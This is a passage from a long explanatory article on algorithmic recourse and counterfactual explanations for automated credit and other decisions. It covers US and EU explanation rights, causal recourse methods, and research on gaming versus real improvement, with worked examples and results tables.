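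Research on other uses of counterfactuals has had mixed results. Upadhyay and colleagues cite work by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne in which counterfactual explanations improved people's decisions more than causal explanations did. In another study they cite, judges assessing defendants before trial first misunderstood counterfactual explanations and then ignored them, relying on their own expertise. So people don't automatically follow an explanation, but most loan applicants lack the judges' experience.

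### What American lenders must tell applicants

Reason codes come from credit scoring. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must by law give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that writing that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

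The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes the official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*. Under the interpretation as it stood in August 2026, a lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The duty also covers factors whose relevance is unclear to the applicant, such as "age of automobile". The CFPB has separately told lenders using AI that they may not tick reasons on its sample forms if those reasons don't accurately reflect the decision.

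The interpretation describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons for a credit score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average of applicants who just passed, or below the average of all applicants. These invented figures show how the choice can matter:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
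|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 60 | 62 |
| Age of automobile | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | 20 |

The applicant loses the most points on income (20) when compared with people who just passed, but on the car (25) when compared with all applicants. On a longer scorecard, the choice of comparison group could determine which factors appear in the notice. For a model that adds up points, a factor's gap from the average of all applicants is its interventional Shapley score with the sign reversed. The notice can therefore amount to a short list of factors chosen by their Shapley scores, with the scores left out.

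Such a list is a truthful account of why the lender refused, but it may be useless as a plan. Suppose the pass mark is 95 and the applicant has 55 points, so raising any single factor to the level of people who just passed would not be enough. The applicant could not learn this from the notice. Buying a newer car would gain points, but if the applicant had to borrow the money, the next loan would be harder to repay.

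In a 2020 paper on the hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations and principal reasons, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan give reasons why an explanation may not translate into action. In Upadhyay and colleagues' summary, suggested changes often treat features as independent when they aren't, and the data don't show how hard a change would be for a given person. An applicant who moves to another city for a better job gains income but loses length of residence, so acting on one reason makes another worse. Upadhyay and colleagues add the example of a lender who advises a parent to earn $10,000 more when the parent can't work extra shifts because of childcare. The parent couldn't act on the lender's reason, even though it would be accurate and legally sufficient.

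Counterfactuals share these problems, although they do include a target. Lenders have a reason to withhold precise targets, since applicants could use them to find superficial changes that satisfy the model. American law lets a lender give reasons for a decision without explaining how to get approved, so an applicant who reads the reasons as instructions expects more than the law requires.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

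European law comes closer to requiring statements about sensitivity. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing too low. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her little, and what it told her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

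An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the agency had to disclose. A court-appointed expert in Austria wanted the agency to hand over the scoring formula, the value it had assigned to the customer on each factor, and a list of comparable scores. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty.

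The Court then suggested something very like a counterfactual explanation. It said the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a variation in her personal data "would have led to a different result", but left that decision to the Austrian court. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, also says only that such an explanation "could" be appropriate. The ruling therefore does not require every company to provide counterfactuals.

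The "result" here is the result of the automated assessment. The Court says the right is mainly meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. For that purpose, the model's sensitivity is the correct thing to report. If the customer learned that a different address would have changed her score, she could object to the use of her address without knowing whether moving house would make her more likely to pay her phone bill.

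Companies can't avoid the duty by calling their model a trade secret. If an agency believes an explanation would reveal protected information, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The customer may still receive only part of the information, so disclosure may not let her test every change she might make.

The GDPR right applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) gives a further right to people affected by decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. It can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider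 harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not mention changes to a person's data or steps toward a better result. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, which is one reason its practical effect is likely to be limited, according to a commentary from AlgoSoc.

It is not entirely clear whether people can use this right yet. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the right's starting date as 2 August 2026. But an amendment to the AI Act, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The affected uses include creditworthiness assessment, according to the law firm Cobalt.

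Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III. A company could therefore argue that nobody can invoke the right until those rules apply.

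### Credit-score simulators

Some companies offer suggestions as well as explanations, either free or for a fee. Credit bureaus and personal-finance apps offer credit-score simulators, in which a user selects an action, such as paying off a card or opening an account, and sees an estimated new score. The companies generally present this score as an estimate and don't promise that the user's score will change by that amount or that a lender will approve an application.

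Using a model's sensitivity this way makes sense for someone who wants a higher score, as long as the simulator changes every input that the action would change. Suppose someone has two cards, each with a $5,000 limit, and owes $3,000 on one and nothing on the other. They are using 30% of their available credit, which many credit scores take into account. Closing the unused card doubles that figure to 60% without adding debt. A simulator that only reduced the number of open accounts would leave out this increase and could get the direction of the score change wrong.

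Even a perfect simulator would predict only the score. If the same person pays off $2,000 of the card balance, the share of credit in use falls to 10%, whether the money comes from savings or a relative's loan, because the family loan doesn't appear in the credit file. The simulator would show the same gain in both cases, but after borrowing the person would still owe $3,000 in total.

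## How does algorithmic recourse work out what a person should do?

Algorithmic recourse searches for an action to recommend to someone a model has turned down, whereas a credit-score simulator shows the result of an action the user has already thought of. Most recourse methods look for the easiest action that would reverse the decision. They differ in which actions they allow and in how they calculate an action's effect on the person's record.

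### The cheapest change a person can make

The nearest approved record may belong to someone ten years younger, which is no use to an applicant. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search only among changes that a person could make. For an applicant with record x, their program looks for the change a that solves

minimise cost(a; x)

subject to f(x + a) = approved, with a in A(x).

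A(x) is the set of changes open to someone with that record. It excludes changes to features that nobody can alter, and it allows some other features to change in only one direction, since people can gain a PhD but not lose one. It also excludes changes that would produce impossible values, such as half a credit card.

The estimated effort depends on how far the applicant would have to move through the population's percentiles on each feature. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) explains that plain differences are a poor measure because they treat a raise of $700 a month as equally hard for someone earning $1,200 and someone earning $8,000. Percentiles help with this, but they still treat a fall as taking the same effort as an equal rise.

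For linear models, the program either finds the easiest change on a grid of allowed values or proves that none exists, usually in under a tenth of a second. Such a proof identifies people for whom no allowed change would lead to approval. For example, if a lender approves only people who have all of three yes-or-no features, and one of these can't be changed, anyone without it will be rejected for as long as the lender uses the model, even if the model is perfectly accurate. Ustun and colleagues suggest that lenders check for such cases before using a model, and that rejection notices list several changes, any one of which would be enough for approval. In their invented example, one option is to go from five credit cards to three, and another is to cut debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

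Writing the new record as x + a, the old record plus the change, makes the causal assumption that everything the applicant leaves alone stays as it was.

### When one change brings another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, test this assumption on a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The bank approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000.

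The applicant's total is $200,000. Editing one input at a time gives two ways to make up the missing $25,000: a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that

savings = 0.3 × salary + U,

where U stands for everything else that affects savings. For this applicant, U is $2,500. An extra dollar of salary adds one dollar to the total directly and another $1.50 through savings, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. At a salary of $85,000 the applicant would have savings of $28,000, and 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000. The edited input asked for a raise two and a half times as large.

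Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of records:

minimise cost(A; x)

subject to h(x′) = approved, where x′ is the record after action A, with A feasible.

Here h is the bank's model. To find x′, one goes through the features in causal order, starting with those that have no causes among the others:

x′_i = x_i + δ_i if the person changes feature i by δ_i

x′_i = x_i + f_i(new causes) − f_i(old causes) if not.

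The function f_i is the part of the structural equation that depends on the feature's causes. The noise cancels because it is the same before and after the action. Only the person's own action counts towards the cost, so the extra $3,000 of savings adds nothing to it. Beretta likens the two approaches to two ways of advising a mountaineer at nightfall. The first is to recommend the nearest refuge in a straight line, and the second is to use a map to find the quickest route, which may lead to a different refuge.

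The formula assumes that an action replaces a feature's usual causes, but some actions add to them. Suppose the applicant gets a raise of $5,000 and a gift of $2,500, and keeps saving 30% of salary. Savings rise by $1,500 from the raise and $2,500 from the gift, bringing the total to exactly $225,000. Treating the gift as fixing savings at $27,500 would wrongly give a total of $217,500 and predict another rejection. Karimi and colleagues provide a second formula for actions that add to the usual causes, and someone has to decide which formula fits each feature.

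They also distinguish features that people can act on directly from features that change only as a result of something else. Nobody can set their own credit score, for example, but it changes when their debts change. This distinction affects proofs that no recourse exists. Suppose the loan applicant can't add to savings directly and can't expect to earn more than $90,000. A program that holds savings at $25,000 would find a highest possible total of $215,000 and wrongly report that no recourse exists, although a salary of $85,000 would be enough because savings would rise with it.

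In a test on German credit data, the older method, which edits inputs, advised a 32-year-old man to wait six years. The causal method advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan. Across 50 rejected people, the older method's advice required 39% more effort on average when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on a causal model that the researchers themselves assumed and fitted, and nobody followed the advice.

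### Why advice from edited inputs can fail

In the loan example, the side effect of a raise helps the applicant, but side effects can also cancel the benefit of a change. Karimi and colleagues describe a team that wants a better yield from its rice paddy and mainly controls where the paddy goes. A counterfactual explanation might recommend higher ground. But temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, and the predicted yield also depends on temperature, so moving the paddy may not improve the prediction. A climate-controlled greenhouse would keep the temperature constant, but the explanation includes neither the greenhouse nor its price.

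*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a numerical example. A lender approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit, and an applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. Editing only the income input, with spending held fixed, gives a required raise of 0.5. But if people spend a share α of any extra income, the applicant needs a raise of 0.5/(1 − α), which is 1 unit when α is one half. If α is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

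Suppose a person follows such advice by changing exactly the features that differ between their own record and the nearest approved one. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, the person ends up with that approved record if and only if the changed features have no downstream features. The proof follows from the formula for x′. If nothing lies downstream, every feature the person left alone has the same causes as before, so f_i(new causes) − f_i(old causes) is zero and the feature keeps its value. If a feature does lie downstream, its causes have changed, so its value changes too and the person ends up with a different record, except in rare cases, which the proof sets aside, where the feature happens not to respond.

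An applicant can miss the intended record and still be approved. Raising salary to $100,000 also raises savings, which puts the applicant well above the approval threshold. The theorem concerns what an adviser can promise from the model alone, before learning whether the side effects help or hurt. Nothing else in this example depends on savings, so the advice to raise them to $30,000 works exactly as stated, but by Karimi and colleagues' measure it takes about twice as much effort as the $10,000 raise.

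An adviser could avoid giving wrong advice by recommending only changes to features that don't affect other features, but the loan applicant would then never hear about the easier option.

### When nobody knows the equations

The causal method requires knowing the causal diagram and the equations. It also assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that the noise can be recovered from the record. Banks rarely know the equations and can't always learn them from data.

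Plečko and colleagues show this with two small worlds. To give their variables everyday meanings, let X be 1 for people who have taken a course and 0 for everyone else, W be a test score, and U be standard normal noise. Approval requires a score of at least 1.

World A: W = X + U for everyone.

World B: W = U without the course, and W = 1 − U with it.

Someone who hasn't taken the course scored 0.5, so their U is 0.5. With the course, they would score 1.5 in world A and be approved, but 0.5 in world B and fail again. Since U is positive as often as it is negative, people with the course have the same spread of scores in both worlds. Even a perfect randomised trial couldn't show which world is the real one, because each person is observed only with the course or only without it.

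Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, use a similar pair of models to prove that recourse cannot be guaranteed in general without knowing the true equations, regardless of the amount or type of data. The exception is again an action that changes only features with no effect on other features. They then propose two methods that aim for a high probability of success, but both still require the causal diagram and the absence of hidden confounders.

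Their individual method assumes that each feature equals some unknown function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. It uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over possible functions that narrows as data come in. Each plausible function implies a slightly different noise value for the person and a slightly different result of the action. The method averages over all of them and accepts an action if

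average of h(x′) ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of h(x′).

Here h is the model's estimated probability of a good outcome, and a larger γ makes the advice more cautious and usually more expensive.

The subgroup method estimates the average result if everyone who matches the person on the features that the action can't affect took the action. Because it doesn't infer the person's noise, it needs no assumption about the form of the equations, but it also loses information about the individual. The loan applicant saves $2,500 more than is typical for the salary. An average person needs a salary of $90,000 for an even chance of approval, so the subgroup method would recommend $90,000 even though $85,000 is enough for this applicant. Someone who saves $2,500 less than is typical needs $95,000, so the same advice would fall short.

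Karimi and colleagues tested the methods on simulated loan applications with seven features, where they knew the true equations. These are the results when the lender's model was a logistic regression:

| How the method handles the equations | Advice that led to approval | Average cost (% of feature range) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Fits one linear model | 19% | 15.4 |
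| Fits one flexible model | 41% | 15.6 |
| Individual method | 100% | 18.0 |
| Subgroup method | 94% | 23.7 |

The least demanding action that would win approval is only just enough, so even a small error in the equations can leave a person short. That probably explains why the single fitted models did so badly here and why a modest safety margin helped so much. With other lending models in the same simulation, the single fitted models succeeded 80% to 94% of the time. In a smaller simulation where the noise didn't simply add to the causes, the subgroup method succeeded 100% of the time and the individual method 95%.

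All of these tests gave the methods the correct causal diagram. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, consider what to do when several diagrams fit the data equally well. In their mortgage example, the data are consistent both with savings reducing debt and with debt preventing saving. The easiest action under each diagram fails if the other is correct. Setting both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both diagrams, because the result no longer depends on which one affects the other.

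Such an action doesn't always exist, so Li and colleagues also allow advice that works under only a chosen share of the diagrams. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 rejected people, relaxing the requirement raised the number who received a recommendation from 341 to 436. But the number whose recommendation worked fell from 251 to 184, so the success rate among people who got advice dropped from 74% to 42%. A lender that counted only the people it advised would have seen an improvement.

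### The person who reapplies

The methods described so far mostly estimate what would have happened to the same person under the same circumstances. But a rejected applicant reapplies some time after acting, and by then some of the hidden circumstances have changed. Karimi and colleagues noted this and suggested using the subgroup method when the noise reflects a changing environment. Plečko and colleagues build their approach around this change, treating a person's noise as partly fixed and partly redrawn.

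Their example is a student who failed an exam and will retake it in two weeks. The score is

score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep,

where office hours is 1 for students who attended and 0 for those who didn't, the other three are hidden and standard normal, and a pass needs a score of 1. The student skipped office hours and scored 0. If everything hidden stayed the same, attending would raise the score to exactly 1, and the student would be certain to pass. In reality, only ability carries over. The expected score is still 1, but fresh draws of stress and sleep give it a variance of 10/3, so the chance of passing is one half. By the same calculation, a student who ignored the advice would pass 29% of the time. The advice is still worth following, but it is worth much less than the fixed-person calculation implies.

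Plečko and colleagues set out conditions, called post-recourse stability, under which ordinary records are still informative about second attempts:

- For features that the action can't affect, the hidden circumstances stay exactly as they were.
- For features downstream of the action, the fixed part of the noise stays the same, and the changeable part comes from the same distribution as before, given the fixed part.

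Together, these conditions imply that, given the values of its causes, a feature has the same distribution after the action as in the original records. They fail if people do better on a test merely because they have taken it before, or if retakes are unusually stressful. If stress is one unit higher on average and sleep one unit lower, scores drop by 2, twice what office hours add.

Even when the conditions hold, we still need to know how closely a person's second draw resembles the first. Plečko and colleagues model this with a copula, a formula that links two sets of ranks regardless of the units in which the ranked values are measured. The calculation for each downstream feature has three steps.

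1. Find the person's rank among people with the same causes. In the simulation behind the loan example, U has a standard deviation of $2,500, so the applicant's savings are at the 84th percentile for the salary.
2. Draw a new rank. A parameter τ controls how closely it follows the old one, from τ = 1 for an identical rank to τ = 0 for no relation. Negative values would reverse the order.
3. Convert the new rank into a value, using records of people whose causes match the person's new situation.

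Repeating this many times gives a probability of approval. With τ = 1, the loan applicant stays at the 84th percentile and needs a salary of $85,000, as in the fixed-person calculation. With τ = 0, the applicant needs $90,000 for an even chance, which is the subgroup answer. Intermediate values of τ give salaries between these two, so the two older methods correspond to the extreme values of τ.

Ordinary records contain each person only once, so they provide no information about τ. An analyst can try several values and see how much the answer changes, as Plečko and colleagues did for applicants in a home-loan dataset. Records of the same people before and after they acted would be better, because the analyst could compare their ranks, choose the τ that best fits the pairs, and test whether the copula describes them at all. In a partly simulated dataset with 5,000 ordinary records and 500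 pairs, the test behaved correctly when the copula was right, and usually detected that it was wrong when the researchers made everyone's rank rise after the action.

If the copula fails the test, the remaining option is to learn each feature's new value directly from its old value, its old causes and its new causes. The old values help because they carry information about the part of the person that doesn't change. In the linear case, with plenty of data, using them cuts the unexplained variance from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation between the old and new noise. A correlation of 0.6 would cut the variance by 36%. This approach works without the stability conditions but requires many pairs.

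Lenders could collect such pairs from people who reapply, but the people who follow advice are not a random sample of those who receive it. Plečko and colleagues' method can correct for this if the decision to act depends only on recorded features. If determined people are more likely both to act and to succeed for reasons the lender can't see, the pairs will make the advice look more effective than it is.

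### Asking people what they can change

A developer usually sets the feasible actions once for everyone, deciding, for example, that income is changeable and age is not. This overlooks people such as a parent who can't work extra shifts. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, propose consulting each person before the search begins. In the simplest version, people sort the features into those they can and can't change. They could also rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or score each one. Features a person can't change become hard constraints on the search, while rankings or scores become soft constraints that penalize difficult changes more heavily.

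Budde and colleagues simulated the answers rather than collecting them from real people. Their loan data had four features that an applicant could in principle change: income, savings, and the size and length of the loan. They randomly limited which of these each applicant could change. One solver was given the true equations and recommended only actions that led to a plausible record, meaning one at least as likely in the data as the applicant's current record. A second, much faster solver used a neural network and favored plausible records without requiring them.

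| Features each person can change | Approved, exact solver | Approved, fast solver | Plausible records, fast solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

The fast solver kept its approval rate high by recommending changes that gave people increasingly unusual records, where both the lending model and the causal estimates are less reliable. The average change that successful advice required rose only a little for either solver. The exact solver's average leaves out people for whom it found nothing, so its small rise isn't necessarily good news.

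Soft constraints were much less damaging. When applicants ranked all four features, the fast solver recommended changing their least preferred one in about 3% of cases, compared with 85% when it ignored the rankings. With the exact solver, the share fell only from 61% to 44%. Applicants can't use a ranking to say that the last feature is impossible to change, so some would still get advice they couldn't follow.

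Differences in what people can change can also create inequality between groups. In another simulation, Budde and colleagues gave applicants an invented race that affected neither their features nor the decision, only which two features they were likely to be able to change. The advice still differed between racial groups in plausibility and in the effort it required, with non-white women among the worst affected. An audit that assumed everyone could change the same features would have found no racial gap.

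### A better route to the same target

In all of these methods, an action succeeds if it changes the model's decision. Their causal diagrams connect salary to savings and altitude to temperature, but they don't need to include the target, such as whether the applicant repays. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that most recourse methods ignore whether a recommended change improves the true outcome. They give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. Improvement-focused recourse adds the target to the calculation. Most of these methods also treat the model as fixed, although a lender may retrain it before the person reapplies.

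For the student who narrowly misses the advanced course, accounting for the causal links among features helps little with this. A causal method correctly calculates that studying also raises the mark, so the student needs only half a unit more of studying, instead of the whole unit that input editing required. But it also correctly finds that a regrade from 3 to 4 would be enough, and it still recommends the regrade if that is easier.

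## Should advice aim at approval or at real improvement?

The hospital that screens its visitors for Covid has the same problem as the advanced course. In König and colleagues' invented numbers, half of the visitors are fully vaccinated, and 91% of vaccinated visitors are free of Covid, compared with 9% of unvaccinated ones. Symptoms appear in 95% of people with Covid and 5% of people without it. A model trained on 2,000 such visitors leads the hospital to admit everyone without symptoms and turn away everyone with them, regardless of vaccination.

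In the example, an unvaccinated visitor with a cough can hide the symptoms with cough drops, which takes 0.1 units of effort, or get vaccinated, which takes 0.5. A search for the easiest way to change the decision therefore recommends cough drops. Accounting for causal links among the features doesn't change this recommendation, because cough drops do change the symptom. But 95% of visitors with symptoms have Covid, and cough drops don't cure it. If all visitors with symptoms followed the advice, the model's accuracy for this group would fall from 95% to 5%.

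Vaccination, by contrast, lowers the risk of infection itself. It doesn't cure anyone who already has Covid, so it makes sense only as advice for a later visit.

### Gaming and improvement

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, note that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school selected students by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with books nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, meaning gaining an unintended advantage without breaking the rules. They model it as a game in which the school publishes its rule and families then decide whether getting in is worth what it takes to change their features.

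Suppose the school wants families with more than 50 books, and a family will buy up to 39 more to get in. The school's best rule is to require 90. Every family with at least 51 books will then reach 90, and no other family will. The selection is as accurate as before, but a family with 60 books now has to buy 30 more for a place it would have got anyway.

In this game, buying books can never help a child learn, because the game assumes that changing the features does not affect the target. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, point out that this assumption rarely holds. Miller and colleagues drop it and compare the average value of the target before and after people respond to a classifier. They say the classifier encourages improvement if the average rises, and gaming otherwise.

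By this standard, the same action can be either gaming or improvement. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Extra contributions are improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but gaming if skilled programmers contribute more without learning anything from it.

A model that relies on effect features does not always encourage gaming, as Miller and colleagues show with the equations of the student example. Suppose a course ranks students by exam mark alone. If studying makes a higher mark easier to get, students might raise their studying by 0.5 and their mark by 1, and their knowledge would rise by 0.5. If they instead raise their marks with exam tricks that take time away from studying, their studying might fall by 0.5 while their mark still rises by 1, and their knowledge would fall by 0.5. The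 ranking rule is the same in both cases, and the outcomes differ only because of how hard each option is for the students.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design classifiers that encourage improvement can also work out what causes what. Imagine a procedure that takes a set of records and a description of people's costs. It either returns a classifier that encourages improvement or correctly reports that none exists. An analyst who knows that contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which causes which, could use the procedure like this:

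1. Make skill the target.
2. Specify costs under which people can change their contributions for free and can't afford to change anything else.
3. Run the procedure. If contributions cause skill, some classifier will get people to contribute in a way that raises skill, and the procedure will return one. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions has no effect on skill, so the procedure will report failure.

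Repeating this for each link would reveal the direction of every arrow in a causal diagram. Ordinary records generally don't contain that information, so a procedure that always works must get it from somewhere else. The proof assumes that wherever there is an arrow, some change to the cause would raise the average of the effect. Miller and colleagues add that their results are "not hardness results per se", since people can learn about causes in other ways, such as experiments.

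*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) shows how a decision-maker can learn which features to reward by experimenting with the decision rule. The decision-maker first publishes a rule that rewards no features and records the average outcome. It then tries several rules on separate groups of people, each rewarding a different feature, and measures how much each rule raises the average outcome. The final rule weights the features in proportion to those gains. In the paper's linear setting, this rule comes close to giving the best possible incentives, and no one has to draw a causal diagram. However, decisions are less accurate during the tests, and the method is practical only when outcomes arrive quickly, so a lender could use it for short loans but hardly for thirty-year mortgages.

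### The cost of removing gameable features

A simpler way to prevent gaming is to remove the features that people can game, but these are often very informative. If the hospital ignored symptoms, its best rule would be to admit everyone who is vaccinated, and its error rate would rise from 5% to 9%. It would admit vaccinated people with symptoms, about 65% of whom have Covid in this example.

Shavit and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a car insurer that can't observe how defensively its customers drive. It considers a discount for each of three features:

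- **Minivan.** Minivan drivers are often careful parents, so the feature predicts fewer accidents. Buying a minivan for the discount doesn't make anyone more careful.
- **Motorcycle licence.** Having a licence lowers accident costs because it helps drivers understand motorcyclists. But learning to ride also makes people more reckless, and overall they become worse risks.
- **Car ownership.** Owning a car has no effect on accidents in itself. But people who buy a new car drive more defensively to protect it, so this discount would make the roads safer.

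The insurer would choose the minivan for accuracy and car ownership for safety, and a researcher who wanted the true coefficients would choose the motorcycle licence. If the insurer could observe every cause of accidents, one rule would serve all three purposes.

In simulations in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a firm that ignored how people would respond to its model could weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve by equalising decision rates between groups. A firm that anticipated the responses could meet the same fairness requirement without this effect.

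### Advice that aims at improvement

König and colleagues let the model keep using symptoms and change the advice instead. Their method, improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR), searches for the action a that solves

minimise cost(a; x)

subject to γ(a) ≥ the chosen level.

Here x is the person's record, and γ(a) is the probability that the target will be favourable after the action. The person can choose how high this probability must be, for example 95%. The model's decision is not part of the problem. König and colleagues argue that also requiring the model to accept the person would either be redundant or rule out actions that help, merely because the model does not detect the improvement.

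Like the causal recourse methods of Karimi and colleagues, ICR has an individual and a subgroup version. The individual version is

γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x).

The method needs the full structural causal model, including the equation for the target. Nobody has observed the person's current Y, so the method infers the noise once for each possible value of Y and weights the two results by how likely each value is. The unvaccinated visitor with a cough has a 99.5% probability of having Covid. In this example's equations, anyone who has Covid without the vaccine would be free of it with the vaccine, so γ for vaccination is also 99.5%. For cough drops, γ is 0.5%.

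The subgroup version again averages over everyone who matches the person on the features that the action can't affect. Vaccination affects symptoms, so there is nothing left to match on, and γ is 91%, the figure for the whole population. This may be the more realistic figure for the visitor too, because exposure to the virus next month probably has little to do with exposure today.

ICR recommends changing only features that cause the target, whether directly or through other variables. Changing any other feature would take effort without making a favourable target more likely, so the successful action that requires the least effort never includes such a change.

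### From improvement to acceptance

The visitor still needs the model's approval. ICR helps with this because it changes only causes. Cough drops break the connection between symptoms and infection, but vaccination leaves it intact, so symptoms are as good a sign of Covid after vaccination as before. König and colleagues prove that the best possible model stays accurate when people change causes, if there are no hidden confounders and people's new records are of a kind that occurred in the original data. The model's average score in the subgroup after the action then equals γ.

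This gives a minimum for the acceptance rate η. Suppose the model accepts people whose score is above a threshold t. Accepted people score at most 1 and everyone else scores at most t, so

γ ≤ η × 1 + (1 − η) × t, which rearranges to η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the minimum is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so at least 90% of the people who follow the advice will be accepted. A stricter threshold of 0.8 lowers the minimum to 75%. For vaccination at the hospital, where γ is 0.91, the minimum is 82%, and the actual acceptance rate would be about 87%.

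The individual version needs a different model for the second decision, because the old record can contain information that the new one lacks. Suppose training adds to skill and skill adds to a test score, with a random bonus of 0 or 1 at each step and a maximum score of 2. Someone with no training and a score of 2 must have received both bonuses, so one unit of training would certainly raise their skill from 1 to 2. But the new record, with one unit of training and a score of 2, could also belong to someone with a skill of 1. König and colleagues therefore propose a model that uses the old record, the new record and the action together.

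### Results on simulated applicants

König and colleagues tested the methods on four synthetic or partly synthetic datasets, with 10 runs of 200 people on each. Two are abstract and have three features each. All the features are causes in one of these, while one feature is an effect in the other. The third concerns whether a programmer has senior-level skill. Its causes are experience and education, and its effects are statistics from the code-sharing site GitHub, such as the number of commits (saved changes to code). The fourth concerns Covid and includes both vaccination and symptoms.

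The table compares causal recourse, which aims at acceptance, with ICR. Both are individual versions with a target probability of 95%. "Refit" means the researchers retrained the model on the same data.

| Dataset | Aim of the advice | Improved | Accepted | Accepted after refit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | Acceptance | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.4 |
| Causes only | Improvement | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.1 |
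| One effect | Acceptance | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.2 |
| One effect | Improvement | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.3 |
| GitHub | Acceptance | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
| GitHub | Improvement | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
| Covid | Acceptance | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.5 |
| Covid | Improvement | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.0 |

Ordinary counterfactual explanations led to even less improvement than causal recourse on the first two datasets (41% and 17%) and to none on the others. On the GitHub data, advice aimed at acceptance was always to polish the profile, for instance by adding commits, while ICR recommended getting a degree or more experience.

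Even when every feature was a cause and gaming was impossible, only about half of the people who aimed at acceptance improved. The advice stopped as soon as the predicted chance of a good outcome passed 50%, so their actual chance was about 50% too.

The cost figures depend on values that the researchers made up. For the GitHub data, for example, they set the cost of a thousand commits at a fiftieth of the cost of one unit of experience. Real improvement did not always have a higher cost. With a target of 75% on the dataset with one effect feature, ICR had about the same cost as causal recourse (2.2 against 2.3), and 77% of people improved with ICR, compared with 25% with causal recourse.

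In König and colleagues' experiments, refitted models usually still accepted people who had followed advice aimed only at acceptance. They accepted 60% to 86% of these people on the first three datasets, depending on the method and target, and more than 90% on the Covid data. These figures don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that a refitted model is unlikely to accept such people, although aiming only at acceptance was riskier than aiming at improvement on the first three datasets. The refits did not include records of people who had already acted on the advice, which would be a harder test. In later work, König and colleagues found that ICR can remain valid under that test in a broad range of settings.

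The subgroup version of ICR sometimes overestimated how many people would improve. On the Covid data, only 90% of people improved when the target was 95%, and only 61% when it was 75%. The subgroup can include people the model had already accepted, so its average may overstate the chance of improvement for someone the model rejected.

In all of these experiments, König and colleagues gave the methods the true causal model. The results show that ICR works well with a correct causal model, but not how it performs with a wrong one. The GitHub dataset assumes that skill leads to commits and never the reverse. If writing public code also makes people better programmers, ICR would fail to recommend an easy and useful step. König and colleagues reply that guiding action without causal knowledge is impossible. That is a fair defence against rival methods, but it doesn't help an employer who has no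 reliable causal model. Avasarala and colleagues, who reduce gaming by designing the model and the advice together, also assume that the causal model is known.

### Reasons to game

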